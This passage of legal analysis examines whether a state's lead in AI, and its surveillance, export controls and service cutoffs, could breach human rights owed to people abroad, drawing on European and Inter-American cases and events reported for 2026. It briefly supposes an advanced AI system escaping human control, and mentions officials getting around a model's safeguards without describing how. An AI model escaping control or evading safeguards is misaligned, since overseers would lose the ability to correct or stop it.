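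The strength of this reply depends on what the law would require State A to give up. Longer safety tests or freer chip sales might reduce its lead. But bans on reading the messages of ordinary people in State B, or on using hospital software to extract concessions, would not slow State A's laboratories. State A therefore cannot fairly claim that the race forces it to spy on ordinary people.

Slowing AI development could backfire if only one side does it, so the obvious course is to bind both. Risse thinks a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI would be sensible, but he admits that it is only "a wish" without a plan for achieving it. He thinks compulsory reporting of serious AI failures and a ban on exporting AI-enabled mass surveillance are more likely to succeed. State A would have trouble asking China to accept that ban while insisting that its own surveillance of foreigners raises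 no human rights question.

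## Whether affecting people abroad brings them within a state's jurisdiction

The clerk in State B can rely on most human rights treaties against State A only if she is within State A's jurisdiction. State A affects her life in many ways, but it has no soldiers or police in her country, and lawyers disagree about whether affecting her is enough. Judges and treaty bodies have applied four tests. The oldest is control of the territory where a person lives. Some decisions rely on control of the person, for instance when foreign agents arrest or shoot someone. Others rely on control of the activity that causes the harm, even if the activity takes place entirely inside the state's own borders. Under the widest test, a foreseeable impact on one of the person's rights is enough.

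The leading decisions are about missiles, poison, wiretaps and greenhouse gases, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. Even if a court finds jurisdiction, it must still decide whether the state did anything wrong.

### From Belgrade to Basra

Most of the cases come from the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 1 of the Convention requires states to secure rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction" and does not mention territory. Neither the United States nor China is a party, so in a claim against either of them these rulings could be persuasive but not binding.

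In April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a missile hit the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade and killed 16 people. One survivor and relatives of some of the dead took the 17 NATO members that were parties to the Convention to the European Court of Human Rights, in *Bankovic and Others v. Belgium and 16 Other States*. They argued that a state's duties abroad should be in proportion to its control there. On that view, a state that could only bomb a city would owe its residents protection from unlawful bombing, but not schools. The governments called this a "cause-and-effect" notion of jurisdiction. In 2001 the court sided with the governments and rejected the case, holding that jurisdiction is primarily territorial and that a single airstrike did not create an exception. By that reasoning, selling a faulty chatbot to people abroad would not bring them within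 a state's jurisdiction either.

The International Court of Justice applied the territorial test to the two Covenants in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. Israel denied that the Covenants applied there, but the judges held that both did because Israel had exercised jurisdiction over the territory for 37 years. The United States relies on the ICCPR's drafting history for its narrow reading, but the judges understood that history differently. In their view, the negotiators had wanted to stop people living abroad from demanding from their home state what their country of residence should provide, and had not meant to free a state from its duties when it exercised jurisdiction abroad.

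Because the occupation had lasted so long, the judges did not need to decide what weaker link would be enough. They did say that Israel must not obstruct economic and social rights in areas of government it had handed to the Palestinian authorities. So under the ICESCR, an occupying state can have a duty not to obstruct these rights even where another authority runs the schools and clinics. State B's government runs them too, but State A isn't an occupying power.

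The European Court of Human Rights loosened its test for jurisdiction in *Al-Skeini* in 2011. Relatives of six Iraqis who had died in British military operations or custody around Basra in 2003 complained that Britain had not investigated the deaths properly. Britain disputed that it controlled the area. The court found that Britain had taken over responsibility for security there, and that its soldiers exercised authority and control over the people they killed in security operations. It held that Britain had failed in its duty to investigate five of the deaths, even though Iraq was not a party to the Convention. The court also abandoned the all-or-nothing approach of *Banković*. A state must secure every Convention right in an area it controls, but if it controls only a person, it owes that person the rights relevant to the situation.

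The Basra reasoning could cover some AI exports. Under the same line of cases, a state may have jurisdiction where it exercises public powers in another country with that country's consent, through its agents or people under their direct supervision. An ordinary software contract would not qualify. But State A's officials might, with State B's consent, run the AI screening system at State B's airports and decide which travelers to stop. A traveler they wrongly detained would then have a good argument that she was within State A's jurisdiction.

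### A poisoned teapot and a war

In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible for the death of the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006, although Russia controlled no part of London and nobody had taken him prisoner. Two Russians had put polonium 210, a rare radioactive poison, into a teapot, and Litvinenko drank from it. The court held that the killers had exercised "physical power and control over his life in a situation of proximate targeting". The operation against him was planned, the men had tried three times and knew that the poison would kill him, and he could do nothing to escape.

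Finnerty (2021) described the ruling in *Carter v. Russia* as a revolution in the court's approach. The court reasoned that a state should not be free to do on another country's territory what it may not do on its own. That reasoning would cover much of what State A's agencies might do with AI, but the word "proximate" leaves it unclear whether remote attacks count. Suppose State A's agents used an AI system to find a dissident's insulin pump online and changed the dose from a distance. The dissident would be as helpless as Litvinenko, and the attack just as deliberate. But Litvinenko's killers had traveled to London to meet him, and the judges did not say how far away an attacker can be.

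*Carter* would also help a claimant from State B who could not get evidence from State A's records, as would the use of circumstantial evidence in the Corfu Channel case. Britain could identify the killers and show their links to the Russian state, but only Russia could know whether they had acted without orders. The European Court of Human Rights therefore left it to Russia, which had refused to hand over its files, to disprove its involvement.

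The court had been much more cautious about open warfare. Eight months before *Carter*, it held in a case about the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia that Russia had no jurisdiction over people its forces attacked during five days of fighting, because neither side had control amid the chaos. Critics complained that this left people without the Convention's protection when they most needed it.

In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights changed course in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands about the war in Ukraine and the shooting down of flight MH17. Twenty-six other European states and Canada intervened, according to Strasbourg Observers (2025), an academic blog about the court. The court's *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) held that everyone affected by Russia's military attacks from 2014 until September 16, 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to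 the Convention, fell within Russia's jurisdiction. The judges reasoned that Russia had planned the attacks over years to take Ukrainian territory, which was the opposite of chaos. By planning and carrying them out, Russia had "assumed a degree of responsibility" for the people they affected. The court's press summary, *Judgment in an inter-State case*, describes repeated violations over more than eight years.

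Some of the language in this judgment would help State B's lawyers. The court spoke of authority and control over "infrastructure" as well as people, and accepted that control could fall short of effective control. A state that dominates AI may have a good deal of power over another country's infrastructure. But the judges tied their finding to an armed attempt to take territory from a neighbor, which they called an "unprecedented and flagrant attack" on the Convention's values, whereas State A wants customers and concessions. A court would have to disregard most of what made the Ukrainian case exceptional to bring State B's people within State A's jurisdiction on this basis.

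### Messages read at home

Surveillance cases have produced a simpler answer. Joshua Wieder, who lived in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, who lived in Berlin, suspected that British intelligence had collected their messages through bulk interception, which gathers communications in huge numbers and searches them afterward. A British tribunal refused to consider their complaints because both men were outside the United Kingdom.

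In *Wieder and Guarnieri* (2023), the Strasbourg court held that the interference with the applicants' privacy took place in Britain, because British officials intercepted, searched and used their messages there. It compared this to searching someone's house while the owner is abroad. Britain therefore had ordinary territorial jurisdiction, and the court did not need to ask whether it controlled the applicants themselves. The court found that Britain had violated their right to private life. Strasbourg Observers (2023) called the judgment laconic and "largely undertheorised". That criticism is fair, because the judges never explained which other rights can be interfered with in one country while the person who holds them is in another.

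The ruling is very useful for cases of AI surveillance. If State A's software scans the clerk's messages in a data center in State A, the search happens in State A, wherever she is. State A might try to avoid this by installing spyware on her phone, so that the first intrusion happens in State B. But its analysts would probably still examine the results in State A, and it would be odd if the more invasive method left her with less protection.

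Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had reached a similar result in 2020 on different grounds. Foreign journalists and others challenged the law under which the German foreign intelligence service monitored the communications of foreigners abroad. The German constitution has no jurisdiction clause, and the court held that it binds German officials wherever they act. Its guarantees of telecommunications privacy and press freedom therefore protected foreigners abroad from German surveillance. The court struck down the rules but gave the legislature until the end of 2021 to replace them. It accepted that the service could keep monitoring people abroad within stricter limits and under independent oversight.

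The Human Rights Committee came closest to saying that affecting people abroad brings them within a state's jurisdiction under the ICCPR in 2014, after the revelations about the US National Security Agency. It told the United States that any interference with privacy must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, "regardless of the nationality or location" of the people under direct surveillance. Kanalan, in *Extraterritorial State Obligations Beyond the Concept of Jurisdiction*, finds this surprising. The committee's earlier comment required power or effective control over a person, and it is hard to say the agency had that over Angela Merkel in Berlin. The reasoning in *Wieder* would avoid this difficulty because it requires control over the search, not over Merkel, but the wording of Article 2(1) would still be an obstacle.

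### Harm that starts at home

Supporters of a wider rule argue that surveillance is only one example of conduct at home that violates rights abroad. If a state licenses a chemical plant that poisons a river flowing into the next country, they say, the people who drink from the river should be able to rely on their rights against that state.

In its 2017 advisory opinion OC-23/17, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that people harmed abroad are within the jurisdiction of the state where the harm began if that state has effective control over the activity and the activity caused the violation of their rights. This applies even if no agent of the state is near them. Colombia had requested the opinion, asking about large construction projects that might damage the Caribbean Sea.

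The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied the same test to climate change in *Sacchi* (2021). Sixteen children from several countries complained that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey had done too little about their emissions. The committee found that each state could control emissions from its territory and that harm to the children was reasonably foreseeable, so the children were within its jurisdiction even if they lived abroad. It dismissed the complaints because the children had not first gone to the national courts. *Sacchi* matters for a claim against China, which is a party to the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The United States is the only UN member that is not a party.

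In July 2025 the Inter-American Court published a second opinion, OC-32/25, at the request of Chile and Colombia. It recognized a right to a healthy climate and required states to exercise heightened due diligence. The opinion deals more with what states must do than with whom they owe these duties to, so the 2017 opinion is still the better authority on the jurisdiction test.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected a broader test of jurisdiction in a climate change case that six young people in Portugal brought against Portugal and 32 other states. They proposed that jurisdiction should depend on control over a person's "Convention interests", such as life and health, rather than over the person. Several supporters of the Maastricht Principles, including Gibney and Erdem Türkelli, intervened to argue that the states' control over emissions was enough to establish jurisdiction.

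In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territory, that these emissions harm people abroad who have no part in those states' democratic process, and that climate change is an existential problem. But it held that these points did not justify a new ground of jurisdiction, because the Convention requires control over the person. The court reasoned that the young applicants' test would let almost anyone in the world bring a claim against any party to the Convention over almost any basic activity, such as farming, housing or transport, and that states would face an "untenable level of uncertainty". It found that only Portugal had jurisdiction, and it rejected the claim against Portugal too because the applicants had not first tried the Portuguese courts.

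Verfassungsblog describes the result as a gap in human rights protection and a mismatch with the Inter-American Court and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. The European Court of Human Rights knew of the mismatch but said that both bodies use a notion of jurisdiction that its own case law does not recognize. It also denied that there was a gap, because each state remains answerable to the people on its territory for its own share of the problem. For AI, this would mean that people in State A could challenge its weak safeguards, but they would have little reason to if the danger fell only on people abroad.

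*Duarte Agostinho* would weaken some AI claims more than others, depending on the harm. The court reasoned partly that emissions come from countless sources and cause damage through a long and unpredictable chain of effects. Lost jobs, declining languages and a general loss of trust in online information are very similar, because many companies' systems contribute to them and nobody could trace one person's loss to one state's decision. But a triage system that turns patients away comes from one company, which keeps records of its tests and may run the model on its own servers. The court expressly left open "more localised transboundary environmental harm", such as the damage a single factory causes. Injuries caused by a single model to patients at a known hospital are more like that damage than like the effects of climate change.

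### Foreseeable impact

The Human Rights Committee set out the widest official test of jurisdiction in General Comment 36, adopted in 2018. The committee reads the ICCPR as placing within a state's jurisdiction everyone whose enjoyment of the right to life is subject to that state's power or effective control. This includes people outside any territory the state controls, if its military or other activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The committee also tells states to regulate activities on their territory that have such effects abroad, including those of companies based there. If the committee is right, State A's weak safeguards could violate the ICCPR when they lead to deaths in State B. The United States rejects the committee's reading.

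Critics of the comment tend to overlook its limits. It concerns only the right to life, so the clerk could not use it to complain about her job or her privacy. It also requires the effect to be direct. If State A's export controls raise the price of chips, so that State B's hospitals buy fewer computers and diagnose some cancers later, the effect may be foreseeable but is hardly direct.

In a decision published in January 2021, the committee applied similar reasoning to a shipwreck. In October 2013 more than 200 people drowned when a boat carrying migrants sank in the Mediterranean, outside Italian waters and in Malta's rescue zone. Passengers had telephoned the Italian authorities, and an Italian navy ship was nearby, but help came late. The committee found that a "special relationship of dependency" between the passengers and Italy had brought them within Italy's jurisdiction, and that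 Italy had violated their right to life.

The committee relied on direct contact with identifiable people in immediate danger, and on the duties that the law of the sea already imposed on Italy. State B's hospitals depend on State A, but a country's general reliance on foreign software has none of these features. A hospital's position would be much closer to that of the passengers on the boat if it called State A's engineers during an outage and only they could restore a system keeping patients alive.

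The European Court of Human Rights does not accept that a state has jurisdiction over people abroad just because its decisions affect them or could affect them. It has held that Belgium did not acquire jurisdiction over visa applicants abroad by deciding on their applications. It also rejected the argument that France had jurisdiction over the mistreatment of French women and children in Syrian camps merely because it was able to bring them home. These rulings are a serious obstacle to any claim that State A must share its models because it alone can. In the French case, however, the court did find jurisdiction over the right to enter one's own country, which is also the right that is hard to explain on the American reading of the ICCPR.

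The German Constitutional Court took a position between these positions in July 2025. Two Yemenis who had lost relatives in an American drone strike in 2012 argued that Germany should have acted to protect them, because American forces sent drone signals through a relay station at the Ramstein air base in Germany. The court said that Germany can have a duty to protect the lives of foreigners abroad if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of the international law that protects life. The Yemenis lost because the court did not find such a danger.

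The decision could matter for countries other than State A. AI companies rent data centers around the world, so a system that State A uses against people in State B may run on computers in a third country. Under the German approach, that third country could not always claim that it had no responsibility in the matter.

### Attempts to put the cases in order

These decisions follow no single principle, and scholars have tried to supply one. Marko Milanovic, whose work on the subject is probably the best known, argues that the duty to respect rights should have no territorial limit, while the duties to protect and fulfil them should depend on control of territory. He reasons that a state can refrain from violating rights anywhere, because it controls its own agents wherever they are. But protecting people from others, or providing for them, takes police and courts, as Uruguay's delegate pointed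 out in 1950.

Koh reads the ICCPR similarly but would require authority or effective control even for the duty to respect, while Milanovic would not. The treaties give Milanovic's reading some support. The European Convention requires states to "secure" rights within their jurisdiction, and Koh's argument about the word "ensure" in the ICCPR also supports that reading.

The division explains several of the cases well. Litvinenko's killers and Britain's eavesdroppers interfered with rights directly. The two German rulings fit almost perfectly, since the court attached no territorial conditions to Germany's duty not to spy on foreigners but strict conditions to its duty to protect them from the Americans. *Banković* does not fit, because bombing a television station also interferes with rights directly. General Comment 36 and the Inter-American opinions do not fit either, because they require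 states to control private companies for the benefit of people abroad.

Under Milanovic's division, the clerk could complain when State A reads her messages, but not when it fails to regulate the company whose model endangers her. The division's main weakness is that AI services make it hard to separate interfering from failing to help. State A interferes if it orders a company to cut off State B's hospitals, but only fails to protect the patients if the company leaves the market and State A does nothing. A government that wanted the hospitals cut off could hint to the company that it would not object to its leaving, and the patients would be no better off than if the government had ordered it.

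Milanovic's limit on the duty to protect also seems too strict when applied to companies. He limits the duty because states lack the means to carry it out abroad, but State A needs no police in State B to require safety tests from a developer whose offices are in State A's capital. In such cases that reason does not apply, and control of the activity is the better test.

Others would assess a state's power over the person case by case. In *Al-Skeini*, Judge Giovanni Bonello wrote separately that a state has jurisdiction whenever it has the power to respect or violate a person's rights. Yuval Shany, a law professor who later helped draft General Comment 36, proposed in 2013 that duties should arise where a state's conduct has a direct, significant and foreseeable impact, or where a special legal relationship exists. This functional approach suits AI because it does not depend on borders or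 physical contact. It is also harder to predict, and the Strasbourg judges criticised the young people's argument about climate change for the same reason.

Kanalan would drop the jurisdiction requirement. He argues that human rights grew out of experiences of injustice and are meant to protect everyone, so it makes no sense for them to stop where a state's control stops. Limiting them to a state's own territory was reasonable when states mostly acted there. States now act everywhere through surveillance, trade agreements and international organizations, and he thinks their duties should have expanded with their operations. He would base these duties on a state's potential to affect people's rights.

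His best argument is that the two Covenants are inconsistent. Both protect the freedom to form trade unions, but on the usual reading the ICCPR protects it abroad only where a state has jurisdiction, while the ICESCR has no such condition. If State A's software helped an employer in State B identify union organizers, the organizers' protection would depend on which Covenant State A had joined. This difference matters for the United States and China, which have each ratified only one.

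However, a state's potential to affect rights is a very weak condition. It is open to the same objection as Principle 9(c) of the Maastricht Principles, that it excludes almost nobody. Kanalan relies on the same limits as the Principles, namely other states' sovereignty and each state's capacity and influence. That makes jurisdiction depend on the content of the duty, an approach the court expressly rejected in *Duarte Agostinho*. His theory makes a good moral case for changing the law, but it goes well beyond what most of the decisions support.

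The environmental group Climate Action Network Europe offered the Strasbourg court a more limited rule. A state would have jurisdiction over serious, lasting and foreseeable harm that began on its territory and that it could control, if the country where people were harmed could not protect them. The judges did not adopt the rule, but its last condition would be useful for AI. State B can protect its patients from a bad triage system by not buying it, but it has no similar way to protect them from a virus that somebody abroad designed with a biology model. The case for holding State A responsible is therefore much stronger for the virus.

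### The four tests and State A

The table assumes that State A's agencies and companies run their systems from data centers at home. The last column applies the foreseeable impact test to all rights, as Kanalan would. General Comment 36 would cover only the entries that involve a threat to life.

| State A's conduct | Control of territory | Control of a person | Control of the activity | Foreseeable impact |
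|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans messages from State B on its own servers | Not met | Doubtful | Met | Met |
| Remotely disables a device to injure a particular person | Not met | Arguable after *Carter* | Met | Met |
| Orders a company to cut off a hospital's AI system | Not met | Doubtful | Met | Met |
| Lets a company export an unsafe medical model | Not met | Not met | Met if the model caused the injury | Met |
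| Refuses to sell chips or new models | Not met | Not met | Doubtful, since the harm comes from going without | Met in some cases |
| Speeds up AI development, which costs jobs worldwide | Not met | Not met | Hard to prove the cause | Met if the losses are predictable |
| Threatens State B's government to win a concession | Not met | Not met | Doubtful | Depends on what State B gives up |

The test of control over territory covers nothing State A does, and the test of control over a person covers almost nothing. A state can therefore become dominant in AI without meeting either of the two tests that governments accept most readily. The foreseeable impact test has the opposite problem, because it allows claims about almost any major policy.

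A test based on control of the activity separates the claims more sensibly. A few companies develop the most advanced models, at sites State A can inspect, and State A can order them to stop. That is closer control than any state has over emissions from its farmers and drivers. The causal-link requirement would then exclude most complaints about prices, jobs and culture. The test becomes less useful after a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model anywhere. State A would have controlled the decision to release the model, but not the harmful use.

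Some case law of the European Court of Human Rights supports this test, although the court has not adopted it by name. *Wieder* rests on where the state acted. The court has also found a limited jurisdictional link where a state opens a criminal investigation into a death abroad, which obliges the state to investigate properly. In *Carter*, it added that Russia's refusal to extradite a suspect separately created such a link, because the refusal prevented Britain from prosecuting him. If patients died in State B and only State A could question the developers and examine the model, the patients' relatives might use the same reasoning to demand an investigation. They would still have to show that the deaths were the kind that requires one, and winning would get them answers about the deaths but would not make the software safer.

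### The strongest test case

Among AI claims, those about surveillance are the most likely to succeed. For example, a journalist in State B might show that one of State A's intelligence agencies collected her messages, that an AI system on government servers in State A analyzed them, and that officials used the results to put her on a watch list. State A itself would have acted, on its own territory, against someone it singled out. She asks it only to stop, so the burden of respecting her rights does not grow with the number of people who have the same complaint. *Wieder*, the German ruling of 2020 and the committee's recommendation to the United States all support her claim, and Milanovic's division would too. Her biggest difficulty would be proof, because intelligence agencies rarely tell people they are on a list.

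But winning her case would limit only a small part of what makes AI dominance worrying. State A could stop reading her messages and still keep its lead in AI, its companies' market share and its power over State B's government.

A claim by hospital patients would test more. Suppose that State A, during a tax dispute, orders a company to shut off the system that monitors intensive-care patients at three named hospitals in State B. The hospitals warn State A's government that people will die, but it refuses to delay the order. The company shuts off the system from servers in State A, and several patients die that night as a result. The case would meet the Inter-American test and the "direct and reasonably foreseeable" standard of General Comment 36. The harm would also be far less diffuse than the effects of climate change.

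State A would answer that it had only ended a service nobody was entitled to, and that under the Strasbourg cases on visas and repatriation, a decision at home does not create jurisdiction merely because it affects people abroad. The patients' best reply is that in those cases Belgium and France had declined to help, whereas State A had switched off equipment that was keeping people alive. This reply is convincing for an overnight shutdown, but it would be much weaker if State A had given the hospitals a year's notice and they had failed to find another supplier.

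## Whether holding a lead is itself a breach, or only what is done to gain and use it

State A had the power to switch off the hospitals' monitoring system long before it gave the order, and would have had it even if it had never given the order. Some critics of AI dominance object to State A having that power at all, while others object only to what it does to gain and use it. If having the power is unlawful, State A has to slow down or share its technology, but if only its conduct matters, it can stay ahead permanently as long as it acts lawfully.

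### No general limit on being ahead

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its ports and supporting the contras, rebels who were fighting its government. The United States complained that Nicaragua's military build-up was so large that it must be planning aggression. The judges refused to consider that complaint. They said in their 1986 judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (usually called *Nicaragua*), that no rule limits a state's "level of armaments" unless that state has accepted the rule "by treaty or otherwise".

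If a state may own as many missiles as it likes, it can presumably own the best AI models, which people mostly use for peaceful work. But nobody had asked the judges whether an arms build-up could violate anyone's human rights, and a state that ratifies a human rights treaty accepts the treaty's limits. The judges were also protecting a small country from a superpower that wanted it weaker. By the same reasoning, if State B began to build its own models, State A could not object merely because they threatened its lead.

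Ten years later, in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) explained that weapons normally become unlawful when states prohibit them, as they did in the conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. States do not need specific authorization to use a weapon. No treaty prohibits a lead in AI, so State A does not need a rule that permits one.

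### Possession and threats

Some states argued in the nuclear weapons case that possessing the weapons was already an unlawful threat. The International Court of Justice accepted that possession can suggest a readiness to use them, and that deterrence works only if others believe in that readiness. But it held that whether a threat is lawful depends on whether the threatened force would be lawful. One of its examples of an unlawful threat was threatening force to make another state follow, or not follow, "certain political or economic paths".

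The court concluded that threatening or using nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defense, with a state's survival at stake. The finding concerned threats and use, so Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a disarmament group's fact sheet, goes too far in summarizing it as a ruling that "nuclear weapons are generally illegal". The judges did not hold that possession alone was unlawful, even though they thought these weapons could "destroy all civilization". This makes it hard to argue that merely possessing advanced AI is unlawful.

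The fact sheet also notes that nuclear-armed states must negotiate disarmament and conclude those negotiations. A state can therefore possess something lawfully and still have a duty to negotiate about giving it up. State B might want a similar duty for AI, but the court relied on a treaty about nuclear weapons, and there is no equivalent treaty for AI.

The rule against threats of force would cover some of what State A might do. Suppose State A hints that its AI agents will cut power to State B's capital unless State B drops its tax on foreign AI companies. Many governments accept that a cyberattack can count as force if it does as much damage as a bomb, so the hint could be an unlawful threat. A hint that State A will end cloud contracts is not a threat of force.

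Having nuclear weapons is easy to distinguish from using them, since no state has used one in war since 1945. State A, by contrast, uses its AI lead every day, when its companies sell services and its agencies analyze data. Its diplomats also benefit from the lead without mentioning it. State B's parliament may drop the tax because its members can imagine what would happen if they kept it. The rule on threats does not cover that, because State A has made no threat.

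### Whether any AI system resembles a prohibited weapon

The UN Human Rights Committee, the ICCPR's treaty body, goes further than the court because it attaches duties to developing weapons. Under paragraph 65 of its *General comment no. 36* (2019), a state that studies, develops or acquires weapons must always consider their effect on the right to life. Autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment should not be "developed and put into operation" unless it is clear that their use would respect that right and other international law. Under paragraph 66, states must not develop, test, stockpile, sell or transfer weapons of mass destruction, and must destroy existing stocks, "all in accordance with their international obligations".

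These paragraphs are not binding, and their wording is more cautious than it first appears. The phrase "developed and put into operation" could allow a state to build an autonomous weapon and keep it in storage. The last words of paragraph 66 seem to tie its duties to what each state has already accepted, so the UN Human Rights Committee did not clearly declare every nuclear arsenal unlawful.

An AI weapon that selects and attacks people by itself falls within paragraph 65, so State A would have to examine it before putting it into service. Biology models are a harder case. If State A trained one to design germs for its army, the model would be part of a weapons program that the 1972 convention forbids. A drug company's model is not a weapon, though a criminal could misuse it, and State A's duty is to take care with it. An AI agent that breaks into networks may hit a single target or spread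 indiscriminately, like a computer worm.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works least well for the general-purpose models that would make up most of an AI lead. The court relied on the unique effects of nuclear weapons, including radiation that nobody can contain "in either space or time" and that can harm later generations. A model that teaches algebra and drafts contracts has no such built-in effect. Some people would answer that an advanced system might escape human control and also be impossible to contain. Strong evidence of this for a particular system would be a good reason not to build it, but not a reason to avoid leading in AI, since an uncontrollable system is just as dangerous if the country in second place builds it.

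The comparison could also hurt State B. Under paragraph 66, states must stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading. If frontier models belonged in that category, State A would have to stop building them, but it would also have to refuse State B a copy.

### When a company's conduct is the state's

Merely holding a lead is probably lawful, so a claim against State A has to rest on something it did or failed to do. State B's lawyers would need to show that the conduct was State A's, that it affected a right, and that it caused harm State A could have foreseen.

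A state is responsible for its own ministries and agencies, but only sometimes for private groups. The contras depended on the United States for money, weapons and training, but the International Court of Justice found too little evidence that the United States controlled them when they committed abuses. It therefore did not treat those abuses as American acts. But it held the United States responsible for supporting the contras and for issuing a manual that encouraged breaches of the laws of war. A government can therefore be responsible for encouraging wrongdoing even when the wrongdoing is not its own act.

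Under Principle 12 of the Maastricht Principles, as published by the International Commission of Jurists, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if it uses governmental authority that the state has given it.

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable the models for every customer in order to comply. Because the order itself was an act of the US government, a foreign user would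 not have to prove that the government controlled Anthropic.

In July it became harder to tell who was deciding access to the newest AI models. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use them, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described a shift of power from companies to the government. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, reported tighter control in both the United States and China.

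A company's refusal to serve a hospital in State B is State A's act if State A's officials choose the customers, but if the company chooses them, State A is responsible only for any failure to regulate it. A government "request" is hard to classify because the company may comply knowing that an order could follow. To classify it, State B would need to see the correspondence between State A and the company, which neither is likely to release.

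### Racing with weak safeguards

When State A speeds up AI development and chooses not to regulate its companies, that choice is the state's own act, even though what the companies' products do is not. The rights to life and health are most at risk, for example if a model misdirects patients or helps someone make a pathogen. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents have made some of the dangers easy to foresee.

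State A's best defense is that a rival would have released a similar model a few months later, so the harm would have happened anyway. But every government in the race could make the same claim, and if courts accepted it, nobody would be responsible for a disaster that several of them had helped to cause. The court's climate opinion also weighs against this defense, because a state can be responsible for its share of a harm with many contributors. The defense is more convincing for job losses, which might only have been delayed if State A had moved more slowly. It is weak for a patient whom an untested triage system turned away, because a rival's future model was not in use at her hospital.

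A country in second place would also be responsible for releasing an unsafe model, although due diligence expects more of the leader.

### Watching and influencing people

State A is clearly responsible for its intelligence agencies' surveillance, because the agencies are part of the state. Reading someone's messages is itself an interference with privacy, so a person abroad whose messages are read does not have to prove further harm. Several surveillance judgments support her claim, although the American reading of the ICCPR would exclude it. A lead in AI lets State A search far more messages, but a state with no lead can also spy unlawfully.

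Influence is harder to judge. If one of State A's agencies runs fake accounts, State A has again acted. If State A's law requires chatbots to follow the official line, as China's rules do, the law is State A's act even though a company writes the software. State A can also foresee that a student in State B will get censored answers if the company sells the same chatbot abroad.

The student may be able to show that an answer left something out, but she could hardly show that the omission changed anyone's vote. She does not need to prove an effect on votes to complain about access to information, although jurisdiction would still be a problem. State B's government would need much more evidence to argue that State A had distorted an election.

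### Chips and models: the controls in late 2026

Denying chips and models is the hardest of State A's four kinds of conduct to judge, because State A is only refusing to sell something. An export ban is clearly an act of the state, but it is much less clear whether the ban violates a right or causes any particular harm.

The newest American controls took effect on November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains them in its guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One of their two main parts requires sellers to get a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

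The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear the chips could end up elsewhere. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. A license requirement lets officials decide who may buy the chips without banning their sale.

No similar license rule applies to models. The November rule removed an earlier export category for model weights, which the government had already stopped enforcing. The government also lifted the June order after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards (Cody 2026, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*). Still, the June order shows that officials can quickly cut off foreign users without a general rule.

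The official purpose of the US rule on remote access is to stop restricted buyers from renting computing power that they may not import. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, also promises to promote American technology abroad for "legitimate commercial purposes". In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) expects much closer scrutiny of sales to data centers abroad.

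There is little evidence of how such controls affect health, education or research abroad, and the department's announcement does not mention hospitals or universities. Cody argues that limits on chipmaking machines have slowed China's access to powerful computing. If so, the controls can achieve their purpose, but it does not follow that any clinic lost a service.

An older software control better illustrates how a vague rule can threaten research that nobody meant to stop. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, adopted limits on "intrusion software". The definition also covered tools that security researchers use for legitimate tests. After researchers and companies objected, the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule to implement the limits.

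The June order shows why causation is hard to prove. Anthropic's other models continued to work, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Cody considers broadly comparable in cybersecurity. A hospital that lost access to Fable 5 could probably have switched, so its patients would have trouble proving that the order harmed them. If State A controlled every good model, switching would be impossible and the patients' case would be much stronger.

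A university in Brazil would have even more to prove. It would have to show that a refused or delayed license kept it from getting the chips, that renting computing power was not a realistic alternative, and that its research suffered as a result. The exemption for American companies may make renting easier, which would help the United States answer a claim about the right to science. It helps less against a claim about self-determination, because a Brazilian buyer can rent from an American company's data center in Brazil but still depends on an American license if it wants its own chips.

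### Principle 22 and the freedom not to trade

Nicaragua also complained about economic pressure from the United States, which had stopped its aid, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent and then imposed a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice said that a state need not continue trade relations "longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or "other specific legal obligation" requires it. The sugar cut did not defeat the purpose of a 1956 treaty between the two countries, but the embargo violated the treaty, which guaranteed freedom of commerce and required a year's notice to terminate it. The United States had given notice on the same day it announced the embargo.

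Maastricht Principle 22, on embargoes, is much stricter. It conflicts less than it seems to with the freedom not to trade, because that freedom gives way to a state's other legal obligations. Supporters of Principle 22 would say that the ICESCR creates such an obligation. This argument is stronger against China than against the United States, but it is uncertain even against China because the ICESCR does not mention embargoes.

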